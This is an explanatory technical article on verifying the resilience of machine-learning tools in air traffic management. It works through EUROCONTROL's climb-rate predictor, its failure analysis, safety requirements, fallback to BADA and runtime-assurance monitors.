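# Resilience of machine-learning components in air traffic management and how it is verified

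## What resilience means for a machine-learning tool in air traffic management

Air traffic management (ATM) is the work of getting aircraft through shared airspace safely and without needless delay. Its best-known part is air traffic control. A controller watches the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, keeps them at least a prescribed distance apart, and tells pilots when to climb, descend or turn. *A White Paper on Resilience Engineering for ATM*, published in 2009 by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, divides even a routine overflight into ten functions, including monitoring, planning, talking to the pilot, coordinating with the next sector and updating the flight data system.

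Flow management works further ahead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes planning that starts years before a flight and narrows to days, then hours, then the flight itself, with people responsible for safety throughout. It identifies the amount of traffic controllers can monitor as the main limit on capacity. Flow managers compare expected traffic with that limit and, where a sector would exceed it, hold flights on the ground or reroute them. In Europe, the Network Manager, a function the European Commission has entrusted to EUROCONTROL, balances demand and capacity across the continent. National air navigation service providers run the control centres and are responsible for their safety.

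Traffic growth is the usual argument for adding machine learning to all this. sUAS News' *SESAR* (2026) gives a forecast of 50% more traffic by 2040 and describes HAVEN, a project that aims to combine automation, AI and cloud computing in a new control platform. HAVEN's intended product is a blueprint. Narrower tools are further along:

- **Trajectory prediction.** A model estimates how fast an aircraft will climb or descend, which sharpens the forecast of where it will be some minutes later.
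- **Arrival spacing.** A model helps to work out how closely one arrival may follow another to the runway.
- **Speech recognition.** Software transcribes a pilot's readback of an instruction and flags a mismatch.
- **Conflict advice.** Software detects that two aircraft will come too close and proposes a way to keep them apart.

The first two are worked examples in the *Concept Paper* on machine learning that EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, issued in March 2024. EASA applied its guidance to them only in part, as demonstrators, so their inclusion does not mean that EASA approved them. Corry (2026) reports in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* that Airbus Protect and the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry demonstrated readback checking in November 2026. EASA's slides include conflict detection and resolution as a use case for air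 traffic services, which is weak evidence about its maturity. Corry also reports that air traffic organisations and suppliers at the November event discussed moving prototypes from simulation into live operations.

### Why testing the model is not enough

In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions, and a reviewer can trace each one back to a requirement. A learned model that predicts an aircraft's climb rate from its weight and the air temperature instead gets its behaviour from a training algorithm, which adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit recorded flights. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) identify this dependence on data as a basic difference from classical software. Their white paper, written by a working group of engineers and researchers in aviation, rail and cars, includes air traffic systems in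 its scope. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, adds that machine-learning systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality or the model itself.

A machine-learning model can have too many possible inputs to test them all. If a model has ten inputs and each can take a hundred values, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and testing them at a million per second would take about three million years. Conventional programs can have just as many possible inputs, but testers can use the structure of the code to reduce the number of tests. If the program handles all aircraft above some weight identically, one test covers the whole group. Delseny and colleagues call such groups equivalence classes and point out that nobody quite knows how to define them for a neural network. Mathematical proof avoids the need to test every combination, but in 2021 it worked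 only on networks of moderate size and for a restricted class of properties.

A model with a good test score can also make more errors in service than one might expect. Delseny and colleagues calculate failures per hour by multiplying a model's error rate by the number of times the system uses it each hour. If a climb-rate model is badly wrong once in 1,000 predictions and a control centre requests 60 predictions an hour, it will make 0.06 bad predictions an hour, or roughly one every 17 hours. This figure assumes that live traffic resembles the test data, and Delseny and colleagues found no practical way to link errors on a dataset to errors in the real world. Whoever installs the model therefore has to assume that it will produce some bad outputs and design the service to withstand them.

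### Four properties and one unfamiliar aircraft

Suppose an airline starts flying a new aircraft type through a centre whose climb-rate model was trained without any flights of that type. The aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, but the model predicts 2,500. After four minutes, the forecast altitude is 4,000 feet too high, which is four times the common vertical separation of 1,000 feet between aircraft.

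*Functional verification* means showing that the component meets its requirements when it works as intended. Here the engineers had tested the component on recorded flights of familiar types and found it accurate enough. That result is still valid for those types, but it doesn't show how accurate the component is for the new type.

EASA, following an older aerospace guideline, defines *reliability* as the probability that an item performs its function without failure for a given time under specified conditions. Even if the server has answered every request for a year, that record is a poor guide when an aircraft type falls outside those conditions.

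A *robust* model would have kept its prediction close to 1,500. It might do this if it had learned how weight and engine thrust affect a climb, because it would then need fewer past flights by the same aircraft type.

A *resilient* system can tolerate the model being wrong by the full 1,000 feet a minute. Software checks the aircraft type against a list of those in the training data, finds no match, discards the model's output and uses a table of aircraft performance instead, as trajectory predictors did long before machine learning. The forecast is less precise and the controller may leave more room between aircraft, but the service continues. A system with a mediocre model can therefore be resilient, and one with an excellent model but no fallback is not, because the controller has no forecast when the model's server stops.

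Whether the check works depends on how the designers described the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions for which the component was designed. If they listed aircraft type as a parameter, the new aircraft type is what EASA calls an outlier, and a simple comparison finds it. If they listed only weight, altitude and temperature, the aircraft may fall inside every range. EASA calls this "novelty", meaning data that is inside the domain only because the description lacks a parameter. The comparison then accepts the input, and the wrong climb rate becomes a silent error, which no runtime check flags.

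In statistics, an "error" is any gap between prediction and truth, and a learned model nearly always has one. EASA reserves "failure" for an occurrence after which a component can no longer function as intended, which includes both loss of function and malfunction. An estimate that is off by 50 feet a minute is probably ordinary inaccuracy, while one that is off by 1,000 is clearly a malfunction, and somebody has to set the threshold between them.

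### Where robustness ends and resilience begins

EASA copied its definition of resilience from the 2021 white paper by Delseny and colleagues. In both, a resilient system can "continue to operate" despite an error or a fault. Their definitions of robustness differ more. The white paper defines it as performing the intended function on abnormal or unknown inputs and giving equivalent responses to similar inputs. For EASA, a robust system keeps its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions. EASA then divides this task, for the machine-learning component, into generalisation, meaning good performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data, and robustness in adverse conditions such as rare combinations, out-of-distribution data and deliberately misleading inputs.

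The word "foreseeable" makes the distinction between robustness and resilience unclear. Airlines announce new aircraft types years ahead, so the unfamiliar aircraft is foreseeable, and on EASA's wording it belongs to robustness as much as to resilience. The white paper defines the boundary more usefully, with a set of nested regions. In the innermost region, the component delivers its expected service. Robustness extends that region to some unusual inputs. In the resilience region, further out, the component fails but other parts of the system keep the failure from spreading. Beyond that, the whole system fails. The new aircraft type could lie in any of the outer three regions, depending on the model and the system around it.

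Delseny and colleagues list resilience as the second of seven main challenges for certifying machine learning, and it is the only one they treat at the level of the whole system. They concentrate on two faults that appear in operation: conditions that differ from those in training, and adversarial inputs, which are crafted to mislead the model. They propose placing monitors around the model to guard against both. A monitor can examine the model's inputs, outputs or internal state, and can switch control to a less capable method that engineers trust more.

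Redundancy is the other classical remedy. A system with two components can detect a disagreement and move to a safe state, and a third component lets it outvote a faulty one and keep operating. Copies of the same model would have the same weaknesses, so the components have to differ. The paper lists several ways to make them differ, each of which guards against a different problem. For example, separate training datasets help against corrupted data, and separate hardware helps against a hardware fault.

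According to the white paper, much of this remained unsolved. Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs were still research topics in 2021, with no guarantee of reliability. Truly different alternatives are hard to find, because engineers tend to choose machine learning for tasks that no conventional method does as well. Finding one is easier for climb prediction than for pedestrian recognition, because an older method exists, though it is less accurate.

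The shared definition also has a gap, because a system that keeps displaying the wrong climb rate has, in the literal sense, continued to operate. Delseny and colleagues cite a better definition from specialists in dependable computing, "the persistence of service that can justifiably be trusted when facing changes", where the changes include attacks, heavier load and a different operating environment. Their white paper mentions this definition but then uses the narrower one, which is how that one reached EASA. Neither definition specifies how much service must continue, or for how long.

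### Resilience as adaptation by people

Safety researchers used the word "resilience" in a broader sense before anyone applied it to learned models. EUROCONTROL's 2009 white paper defines it as a system's intrinsic ability to adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance, so that it can sustain required operations under expected and unexpected conditions. Woltjer, in *An overview of agility and resilience from crisis management to aviation*, attributes this definition to Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering.

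The argument for resilience starts from the claim that procedures are always incomplete. Controllers fill the gaps by adjusting what they do. These adjustments are approximate, because time and information are short, but they usually work. Occasionally several combine badly. EUROCONTROL's example is the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, which analysts could explain afterwards but few people would have thought credible beforehand. On this view, the habits that cause an occasional accident also keep traffic moving every other day, so safety staff should study ordinary work as well as accidents, because if one operation in 10,000 goes wrong, 9,999 go right. A later EUROCONTROL white paper, *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, uses the name Safety-I for the more common view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong.

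The broad definition includes responses that fault tolerance leaves out. In the example, a controller may see on the radar that the new aircraft is lagging behind its predicted climb, give it more room, and warn the colleague who takes over the shift. No list of faults and fallbacks would contain that response. But the broad definition is very hard to test against because it sets no threshold for failure. In 2009 EUROCONTROL itself put the use of resilience engineering in air traffic management at the feasibility stage. Controllers also need spare time to adapt. If a prediction tool has allowed more aircraft into the sector than the controller could handle without it, the controller may have little time to improvise when the tool goes wrong. EASA similarly warns authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

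A third meaning comes from security, where Leyli-abadi and colleagues connect resilience with preventing, responding to and recovering from adversarial attacks. This matters for any networked system, but it leaves out problems that involve no attacker, such as an unfamiliar aircraft.

The narrow definition is the best place to start when verifying a tool, because a tester can introduce a fault and watch what happens, but it needs two changes. First, it must state the level of service that has to survive the fault, so that a tool that keeps operating but gives wrong outputs doesn't count as resilient. Second, following resilience engineering, the test must cover the functional system, which includes people and procedures as well as equipment.

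### Levels of AI and grades of software

How much people can contribute to resilience depends partly on what the tool leaves for them to do. EASA classifies applications by how they divide decisions and actions between the system and its user, and its 2024 concept paper covers four levels.

| Level | EASA's description | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The user decides and acts; the system supports with information |
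| 1B | Assistance in choosing decisions and actions | The user decides and acts; the system helps with the choice |
| 2A | Human–AI cooperation | The system may select and carry out actions; the user oversees and can override |
| 2B | Human–AI collaboration | As at 2A, with closer joint work between user and system |

A display of predicted climb rates would probably count as 1A and a ranked list of ways to resolve a conflict as 1B. Software that issued the instruction itself, under the controller's supervision, would reach Level 2. Level 3, advanced automation, gives the system full authority, with remote monitoring at 3A and no user involvement at 3B. EASA's 2026 account also includes a Level 0, for automated information processing with no direct user and no link to decisions. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA released in June 2026 for ten weeks of comment, covers Level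 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

A second scale, the software assurance level (SWAL), sets how rigorously software must be developed according to the harm that a failure could contribute to, with 1 the strictest. The two scales measure different things, so a tool that only displays a number can still need a strict SWAL if controllers use that number to space aircraft.

In its 2024 paper, EASA initially excludes supervised learning applications, in which a model learns from labelled examples such as recorded climbs, if their machine-learning component contains software at SWAL 1 or 2. For unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels, it accepts only SWAL 4. EASA set these limits because there is little operational experience with the guidance and there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the hardest objectives. It intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

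EASA also rules out any reduction of the assurance level for items inside the component. On a plain reading, a designer cannot use a good fallback to justify developing the model less rigorously. The fallback may still strongly affect the level first assigned to the function, since that level depends on the harm a wrong, late or missing output could contribute to once it reaches the rest of the service.

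## Working out what a failed model would do to the service

EUROCONTROL's climb- and descent-rate predictor supplies one input to a much larger calculation. For each flight, the Network Manager computes a 4D trajectory, a forecast of the aircraft's position in three dimensions and in time. The climb and descent are hard to forecast because nobody can reliably assess the take-off weight a few hours before departure, controllers restrict climbs unpredictably, airlines differ in how they ask their crews to fly, and the weather departs from the forecast (Krastev, 2021, *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation*). The older method takes climb rates from BADA, a static database of aircraft performance. EUROCONTROL's engineers trained a deep neural network on past flights to estimate the rates instead.

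A neural network passes its inputs through successive layers of simple calculations. EASA describes this one as having six hidden layers and ten inputs, including the aircraft type, the airline, the coordinates of both airports, the day of the year and the climb rate from the older method.

A program called Curtain gets a rate from the neural network and uses it to build the climb or descent part of the trajectory. Several of the Network Manager's systems share Curtain, including the one that processes flight plans and the one that compares traffic with capacity. They recompute a trajectory when an airline changes or delays a flight, when a position report shows that the aircraft has left its forecast path, and when planners simulate a restriction. EASA gives a rough estimate of 300 million trajectories for a normal day with 30,000 flights, which works out to 10,000 per flight, or almost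 3,500 a second.

A separate server would add too much delay at this volume, so EUROCONTROL packaged the neural network as a software library that runs inside the same process as Curtain. EASA calls that process mission-critical because the whole flow management system fails if the process does. A crash in the library could therefore stop the system, even though the library only supplies a climb rate.

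### Who may assess what

The Network Manager does not separate aircraft, which limits what it may conclude about safety. Under *Annex III to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017), EASA's guidance on the European regulation for air traffic management providers, only a provider of air traffic services, such as a control centre, can identify hazards and assess their risks. That provider performs a *safety assessment* to show that a change is acceptably safe. Every other provider, including the Network Manager, performs a *safety support assessment* to show that the changed service behaves only as specified in a specified context, which EASA calls being "acceptably trustworthy".

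If the predictor puts an aircraft 4,000 feet too high, the Network Manager's analysts record an incorrect trajectory and work out how to prevent or contain it. The control centre has to assess whether the error could bring two aircraft together, because that depends on how the centre uses the trajectory. By contrast, control centres will use EUROCONTROL's arrival-spacing tool directly, so the tool's generic safety assessment starts from three hazards: an encounter with wake turbulence, a collision on the runway and a collision in the air.

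Krastev recorded ways in which users of the Network Manager's services could contain a failure but, as a precaution, gave them no weight in the analysis. Each control centre therefore needs to know how the trajectories can go wrong before it can do its own assessment, and EASA expects providers to arrange to share this information through formal agreements.

### From a failed prediction to a degraded service

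EUROCONTROL's analysis has four steps, and the first is to find everything the change affects. Under EASA's guidance, analysts list the components they will change, add those whose behaviour might change as a result, and repeat the search from those until they find nothing new. Krastev starts with the new machine-learning component and Curtain, which needs modification to call it, while the servers stay the same. Krastev then follows the trajectory into flight planning, flow management and the assignment of the codes that identify aircraft on radar.

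Krastev treats people and procedures as unaffected because staff can still check whether a trajectory looks realistic. This check is a weak safeguard, because staff can look at only a tiny fraction of 300 million trajectories a day, and people who know how the older method goes wrong may not recognise the errors of a new one.

The second step is *failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA. Analysts take each component, list the ways it could fail, and follow each failure up to its effect on the service. Guide words help them to avoid gaps. EASA's list has thirteen, including "more than", "less than", "later than", "reverse of" and "other than". Applied to a climb-rate predictor, they lead to failures such as these:

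- No rate comes back, because the library has crashed or run out of memory.
- The rate arrives later than Curtain needs it.
- The rate is impossible, such as a negative number for a climb, and a simple check can reject it.
- The rate is plausible but wrong, such as 2,500 feet a minute for an aircraft that climbs at 1,500.
- The rate is correct for a different flight or a different band of altitude.

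The Network Manager had already specified the degraded modes of its services. Krastev found that the predictor could cause six of them and added no new ones.

| Service | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | DGM10: incorrect or partial flight plan data | DGM06: total interruption |
| Flow and capacity management | DGM15: incorrect figures for demand, or incorrect balancing of demand and capacity | DGM11: total interruption |
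| Assignment of radar codes | DGM19: incorrect code | DGM17: total interruption |

*Integrity* here means that the output is complete, accurate and consistent, and *availability* is the probability that the service behaves as specified over a given time. Krastev classes a failure as a loss of integrity if it affects one or a few trajectories, and as a loss of availability if it affects several, many or all.

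None of the six modes describes a service that is running but wrong about a large group of flights. If the neural network gives wrong but plausible rates for 2,000 flights, too many trajectories are wrong for the failure to count as an integrity problem under this rule. It does not fit the three availability modes either, because those are all total interruptions and the service is still running.

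In the third step, technical staff held guided brainstorming sessions in which they took each failure from the FMEA and looked for causes in the new or affected parts. When they found a cause, they usually wrote a requirement to prevent it or make it less likely. For example, a component that uses up the server's memory might cause a total interruption, which leads to requirements for load tests and for monitoring memory in operation.

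The fourth step is to argue, with evidence, that the finished system meets the requirements. Krastev prepared a table for this evidence but left it empty, to be filled in only if the Network Manager decided to put the predictor into service. EASA's 2024 version still describes the step in the future tense. The published analysis therefore shows what EUROCONTROL thought the system needed, but not whether the system had it.

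### The eighteen requirements

Thirteen requirements come from the analysis of failures. The other five, R-14 to R-18, come from a separate analysis of how the system should behave when nothing has failed.

| Group | Requirements | Degraded modes | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | R-01: Curtain can calculate the rate in another way, for example from BADA | All six | Both |
| | R-05: rules govern the use of the other calculation | DGM10 | Integrity |
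| Detection | R-02: the component returns an error code if it can detect that a prediction is wrong; R-03: Curtain has its own means of detecting this | DGM10 | Integrity |
| | R-04: Curtain checks predictions against set criteria; R-10: dedicated tests refine the threshold for a valid prediction | DGM10, 15, 19 | Integrity |
| Timing and load | R-09: software times each prediction and raises an alarm above a threshold; R-11: load tests; R-12: monitoring of memory, disk and processor | DGM06, 11, 17 | Availability |
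| | R-17: the component handles up to 100 requests a second | Normal operation | |
| Learning assurance | R-06: learning assurance to improve generalisation | DGM10 | Integrity |
| | R-14: industry-recognised technology; R-15: checks of generalisation on real flight plans | Normal operation | |
| Testing and software rigour | R-07: adequate tests of the component; R-08: tests of TensorFlow, the software that runs the neural network | DGM10 | Integrity |
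| | R-13: software assurance level 4 | DGM10, 15, 19 | Integrity |
| Interface | R-16: the component has an interface for Curtain; R-18: Curtain processes the rates it receives | Normal operation | |

R-01 is the most important requirement because it is the only one that protects against all six degraded modes. But an alternative calculation inside Curtain does not help if the library crashes the process that Curtain runs in. The timing requirement, R-09, specifies an alarm when a prediction is slow, but it does not state that Curtain must stop waiting and switch to the fallback. R-05 sets rules for switching, but only for incorrect flight plan data.

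The limit in R-17 is also puzzling. At 100 requests a second, the component can make 8.64 million predictions a day, but the Network Manager computes about 300 million trajectories a day. The figures are consistent if at least 35 copies share the load, or if most trajectories need no new prediction. EASA says that several trajectory processes can run in parallel but doesn't say how many, and R-17 doesn't specify whether the limit applies to one copy or to all of them.

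Several other requirements are too vague to verify. Under EASA's guidance, each requirement should be a correct, complete and unambiguous statement of the desired behaviour. Two engineers could disagree about whether a test programme meets the requirement for "adequate tests" in R-07, and R-04 does not specify the criteria for a valid prediction. These gaps are normal in an exploratory draft, but an authority could not approve the component until they were filled.

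Krastev places a general requirement above the five for normal operation, which is that the new rates shall "in general" make trajectories more accurate than BADA does. Krastev includes "in general" because BADA may do equally well on some flights, such as those where controllers impose no restrictions. The requirement gives no figure for the improvement because, according to Krastev, nobody could estimate it credibly before an evaluation in operation. As written, however, it would allow the neural network to be much worse than BADA on one aircraft type if it was better overall.

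### Testing the three assumptions

Krastev lists three assumptions, each with a justification, and EASA reproduces them.

Assumption A-01 is that if the system runs out of resources, Curtain and other processes will be affected as well as the machine-learning component. The assumption is correct because they all share the same memory, disk and processors. This sharing allows a common-cause failure, in which a component that consumes all the memory disables both itself and its fallback. The load tests and the monitoring in R-11 and R-12 make that less likely, but only separate resources would remove the cause.

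Assumption A-03 is that Curtain cannot fail to compute an alternative rate for all flights. The evidence for this is better than for most claims about software, because the function has worked in operation for years. But it worked in a version of Curtain that did not call a neural network, and on a server that did not host one. In the new design, the system may need this function when memory is short, and according to A-01 that shortage affects Curtain for every flight. The assumption is reasonable for an isolated bad prediction but weak for a general failure. Krastev applies it only to integrity.

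A-02 is the most doubtful. It states that, by design, "consecutive incorrect rate prediction for different flights cannot occur". The justification is that developers will find any such series during development and integration testing and then improve the model. This is a testing plan, and it doesn't identify any design feature that would prevent the errors.

The assumption would be sensible if a neural network's errors were independent, but they are not, because the network uses the same learned parameters for every flight. If those parameters give the wrong answer for one aircraft type, they will do so each time that type takes off. If errors were independent and one prediction in 1,000 were wrong, the chance that five given flights would all have wrong predictions would be one in 10¹⁵.

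Training can easily leave such an error in place. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that learning methods tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes on uncommon ones. EUROCONTROL's engineers trained the neural network to minimise its average absolute error. Suppose that error is 100 feet a minute and a rare aircraft type supplies one training example in 1,000. If the network is wrong by 1,000 feet a minute on that type, the average rises only to 100.9 feet a minute. So small a rise has little effect on training and gives an engineer looking at the overall score little reason to investigate.

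Shared conditions can also produce a run of errors across different aircraft types. None of the ten inputs is a weather measurement. On an unusually hot day the air is thinner and aircraft climb more slowly, so the predictor may overestimate the climb of every departure from an airport, unless the rate from the older method already reflects the heat.

The software around the neural network is another source of errors that affect many flights. It scales each input using statistics from the training data and converts categories, such as aircraft types, into numbers. If an update installs a new neural network but keeps the old statistics, every prediction may shift at once. Engineers can also configure this software to replace invalid inputs with acceptable values. If it replaces an unknown aircraft type with a common one, all flights by the unknown type will receive the common type's climb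 rate.

EASA's paper also directly weakens A-02. In 2024, EUROCONTROL had not yet investigated how the predictor behaves with an unknown airport or aircraft type, which are the first cases one would check for errors affecting a whole class of flights.

Designers can more safely assume that the predictor will at some point be wrong about every flight in some group. They then have to find out how large such a group could be, how quickly anyone would notice, and whether the fallback could handle all of those flights at once. EASA's newer guidance supports this approach and suggests that developers study the regions of the operational design domain where large errors cluster, and limit the design or its use accordingly. EUROCONTROL's case was written for the first issue, from 2021.

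### Failures that a component-by-component analysis misses

FMEA works best when engineers can specify exactly what a component should do, because any departure from that is a failure. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Goodloe notes that the only specification for many learned models is a large set of examples. Nobody can write down what makes a picture show a cardinal, for instance. A predicted climb rate is easier to check, because radar later shows how fast the aircraft climbed. But that measurement isn't available when Curtain needs the prediction, so three kinds of failure can still escape the analysis.

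*Silent errors* are the most obvious gap. R-02 to R-04 protect only against wrong predictions that software can detect. If Curtain accepts any rate between 500 and 4,000 feet a minute, the wrong rate of 2,500 will pass. A more elaborate check that looks for unfamiliar inputs can also miss silent errors. The National Academies explain that a neural network may learn only the features it needed for its training task. If a new kind of input differs in some other respect, the detector may treat it as familiar.

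The monitoring that Krastev proposes would not reveal silent errors either. It measures integrity by the number of incorrect outputs that people report and investigate over twelve months, and by the time from each report to the correction. Errors that nobody reports are therefore not counted. If the predictor is wrong about one aircraft type for six weeks before anyone complains, and engineers correct it two hours after the first complaint, the recorded recovery time is two hours.

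The predictor and its fallback can have correlated errors. The neural network takes the older method's climb rate as an input, and that rate appears to come from the same BADA data that the fallback would use. If BADA has a wrong value for an aircraft type, the fallback will repeat it and the predictor may be wrong as well. Comparing the two rates would then be a poor check, since they could match and both be wrong. EASA's general guidance is that where a design relies on independent items, the developer should check that their errors are uncorrelated. An FMEA that considers one failure at a time does not naturally include that check.

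*Gradual decline* has no single moment of failure to analyse. Suppose a model's average error is 100 feet a minute on most aircraft and 400 on one new type. If that type grows from 1% to 10% of flights, the overall average error rises from 103 to 130, although the software has not changed. The National Academies describe this as a form of distribution shift, in which rare cases become common and the error rate rises. To detect it, EASA wants developers to record operational data and to set metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. Krastev's criteria count reported errors, interruptions and hours of lost service, all of which can stay the same while average accuracy falls.

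Some hazard methods start from the harm instead of the component. One of the best known is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who gives which instructions and on what information. For each instruction, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: it is not given when needed, is given when harmful, is given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or is stopped too soon or continued too long.

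In flow management, one such instruction is to hold flights on the ground because a sector will be too busy. Suppose the predictor overestimates how fast a common aircraft type climbs. The forecast then shows those flights leaving a low sector early, the sector appears to have room, and the flow manager doesn't hold any flights. But the aircraft are still there when the next group arrives, and the controller has too many to handle. Every component has run normally and every climb rate has passed its check, so an FMEA could easily miss the scenario. An analyst using STPA reaches it by starting from the missing instruction, and doesn't need to know in advance why the forecast was wrong.

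STPA needs flow managers and controllers to take part, whereas the Network Manager's safety support assessment extends only as far as the output of its own services. STPA also does not produce probabilities and cannot identify the flights on which a model makes errors, so analysts still need error figures for each aircraft type, airport and season.

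## Building the fallback and the checks that trigger it

Given the Network Manager's volume of traffic, software has to detect when a climb rate is missing or unfit to use, obtain another one, and decide when to go back to the model. Krastev's requirements list most of the components needed but don't specify how they should work.

### Detecting a bad or missing output

The simplest signal is an error code from the machine-learning component itself. The library can return one if the model fails to load, a field is missing or an airport is not in its tables. It cannot return one when it predicts 2,500 feet a minute for an aircraft that climbs at 1,500, because nothing inside the library has failed. If engineers have set the library to substitute a common aircraft type for an unknown one, it returns a normal-looking rate and hides a fault it had already detected. It is safer to return the error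 and let Curtain, the trajectory program, use the older rate.

Curtain can also check the rate from outside. The simplest check is a fixed range, but the limits have to be sensible. According to EASA, EUROCONTROL's engineers removed training samples with climb rates above 1,000 feet a minute as probably unrealistic, which was about 0.1% of 400 million samples. Airliners routinely climb faster than that, so the figure is probably a misprint. A runtime check with the same limit would reject much of the day's traffic.

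A narrower check compares the model's rate with the rate from BADA, the older performance database. Suppose BADA gives 2,000 feet a minute and Curtain accepts anything within 30% of it, or 1,400 to 2,600. The wrong prediction of 2,500 passes. Tightening the limit to 20% would catch it, but would also reject a correct prediction of 1,500 for a heavily loaded aircraft, and such flights are the reason for having the model. Each false alarm here only makes the forecast slightly worse. False alarms would matter more on an arrival-spacing display, where every one changes what the controller sees.

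A time limit is harder to build than Krastev's requirement for an alarm suggests, because Curtain calls the library as an ordinary function and waits for it to return. Curtain can measure a five-second delay only after it has happened, and can't measure the delay at all if the library never returns. Enforcing a limit requires a separate thread or process that can stop waiting and move on. Curtain could also obtain the BADA climb rate first and treat the model's rate as an optional improvement. This should add little work, because the BADA rate is already one of the model's inputs.

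Slow predictions also create a backlog. A component that handles 100 requests a second, one at a time, has 10 milliseconds for each. If each prediction starts to take 50 milliseconds, the component completes only 20 a second, and after a minute at full load 4,800 requests are waiting. The time limit therefore has to include time spent in the queue.

Monitoring memory, disk and processor load can give warning before anything fails, for example when memory use creeps up over several days. The monitor should run outside the process it watches, or it will stop when that process does. If memory runs out in seconds, an engineer cannot respond to an alarm in time, so the software should be able to switch the model off while there is still enough memory for the older calculation.

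None of these checks can catch a wrong but plausible climb rate at the moment Curtain needs it, but position reports can reveal the error a few minutes later. The Network Manager receives about five million of these reports a day, or more than 160 per flight. Software could compare them with the predicted climbs and group the errors by aircraft type and airport. If five consecutive flights of one type climb 1,000 feet a minute more slowly than predicted, the software could switch that type to BADA before the sixth. It would have to exclude climbs that a controller had interrupted. Krastev's list doesn't include such a check, although the check would be the most direct protection against an error that affects a whole class of flights.

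### Choosing what takes over

For climb rates, BADA is close to an ideal fallback. It gives the same kind of answer, needs no human action and handled all the predictions before the model existed. It is somewhat less accurate. EASA reports that in replays of three days in 2020, the model improved a network-level measure by 4.6% to 6.1% on average, so a day on the fallback would lose roughly that much.

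EUROCONTROL's arrival-spacing tool needs a different kind of fallback. It shows the controller two markers behind each arriving aircraft. The first shows the minimum separation, which the tool converts from time into distance for the current wind. The second adds a buffer because the gap shrinks as the leading aircraft slows to land. If the calculation of the minimum fails, controllers can go back to a table of conservative fixed distances.

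The fixed distances reduce landing capacity in a headwind. Suppose the table requires 4 nautical miles between aircraft. At a ground speed of 140 knots, the second aircraft is 103 seconds behind the first, which allows 35 landings an hour. If a headwind cuts the ground speed to 110 knots, the same distance takes 131 seconds and the rate falls to about 27. An airport that has scheduled 35 arrivals an hour would have to delay some of them.

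Another option is to withdraw the advice and show nothing. This suits a ranked list of ways to resolve a conflict, provided the controller could handle the same traffic without it. It suits the buffer marker less well. EASA points out that controllers are typically neither used to working out that distance themselves nor trained to do it, so they would probably need to leave wider gaps. The display must also make the withdrawal obvious, because a marker that stays on the screen after the calculation has stopped looks the same as a valid one.

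The last fallback is the controller, whose ability to take over needs separate tests. At the design stage, the main question is how much traffic a controller can handle without the tool.

### Switching without flicker

Software can switch to the fallback for a single request, a group of flights or the whole tool. Switching per request keeps the model in use wherever it works. But if the model is failing everywhere, each request still has to fail before BADA takes over, and nobody may notice, because every trajectory arrives with a usable rate. Curtain should therefore count the rejections and stop using the model for an aircraft type, an airport or all flights once the count passes a limit. According to EASA, the library already has functions to remove a predictor or swap two. Engineers could use these to retire a faulty model.

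Frequent switching between the model and BADA also causes a problem, because the Network Manager recalculates each flight many times. Suppose the model predicts that a flight will climb at 1,500 feet a minute, BADA predicts 1,800, and small changes in the inputs keep moving the model's prediction across the check's limit. Ten minutes into the climb, the two forecasts differ by 3,000 feet, so the flight could appear in a busy sector's count, disappear and reappear from one recalculation to the next.

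The usual remedy is to make it harder to return to the model than to leave it. Curtain might reject a prediction that differs from BADA by more than 30%, but accept the model again for that flight only once the difference is below 20%. It could also keep the BADA rate until the climb is over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a robot control system with the same asymmetry, which returns to the high-performance controller only when it is both safe and stable. The simplest rule for the whole tool is to let software switch it off but require an engineer to switch it back on.

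Some designs correct the output gradually instead of switching, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) compares the two approaches for control systems. For a climb rate, the nearest equivalent to gradual correction would be to move an unacceptable prediction to the closest acceptable value. That avoids jumps but is a bad idea here, because it would turn an absurd 9,000 feet a minute into, say, 4,000, which is still wrong but no longer looks absurd.

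### Runtime assurance and its limits

Engineers developed this arrangement for control systems long before they applied it to neural networks. A complex function that nobody can fully verify normally controls the system, and a monitor switches between it and a simple backup. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 paper that called it the Simplex architecture, and to Lui Sha's 2001 phrase "using simplicity to control complexity". Its original purpose was to let engineers safely try new control software on a running system. For machine learning, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting the model's authority to situations where the safety assumptions hold, without having to verify the model itself.

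The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European space standards body, recommends this pattern under the name "safety cage". In aviation it is usually called runtime assurance, and the main standard is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its committee wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says that it may also apply to ground systems and that a human may serve as the backup. The standard adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor and the backup use them, so that a bad input doesn't cause errors in all the parts at once.

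ASTM uses two limits. The outer one marks the edge of what is safe, and if the system crosses it, runtime assurance has failed. The inner one triggers the backup and must leave it enough room to act. Suppose one arrival is closing on another at 20 knots, and it takes 30 seconds to detect the problem, alert the controller and slow the aircraft. The gap shrinks by 0.17 nautical miles in that time, so the alarm must go off while the gap is still at least that much above the minimum.

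The standard also defines where the protection applies:

coverage = (conditions that at least one backup can handle) ∩ (conditions where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour)

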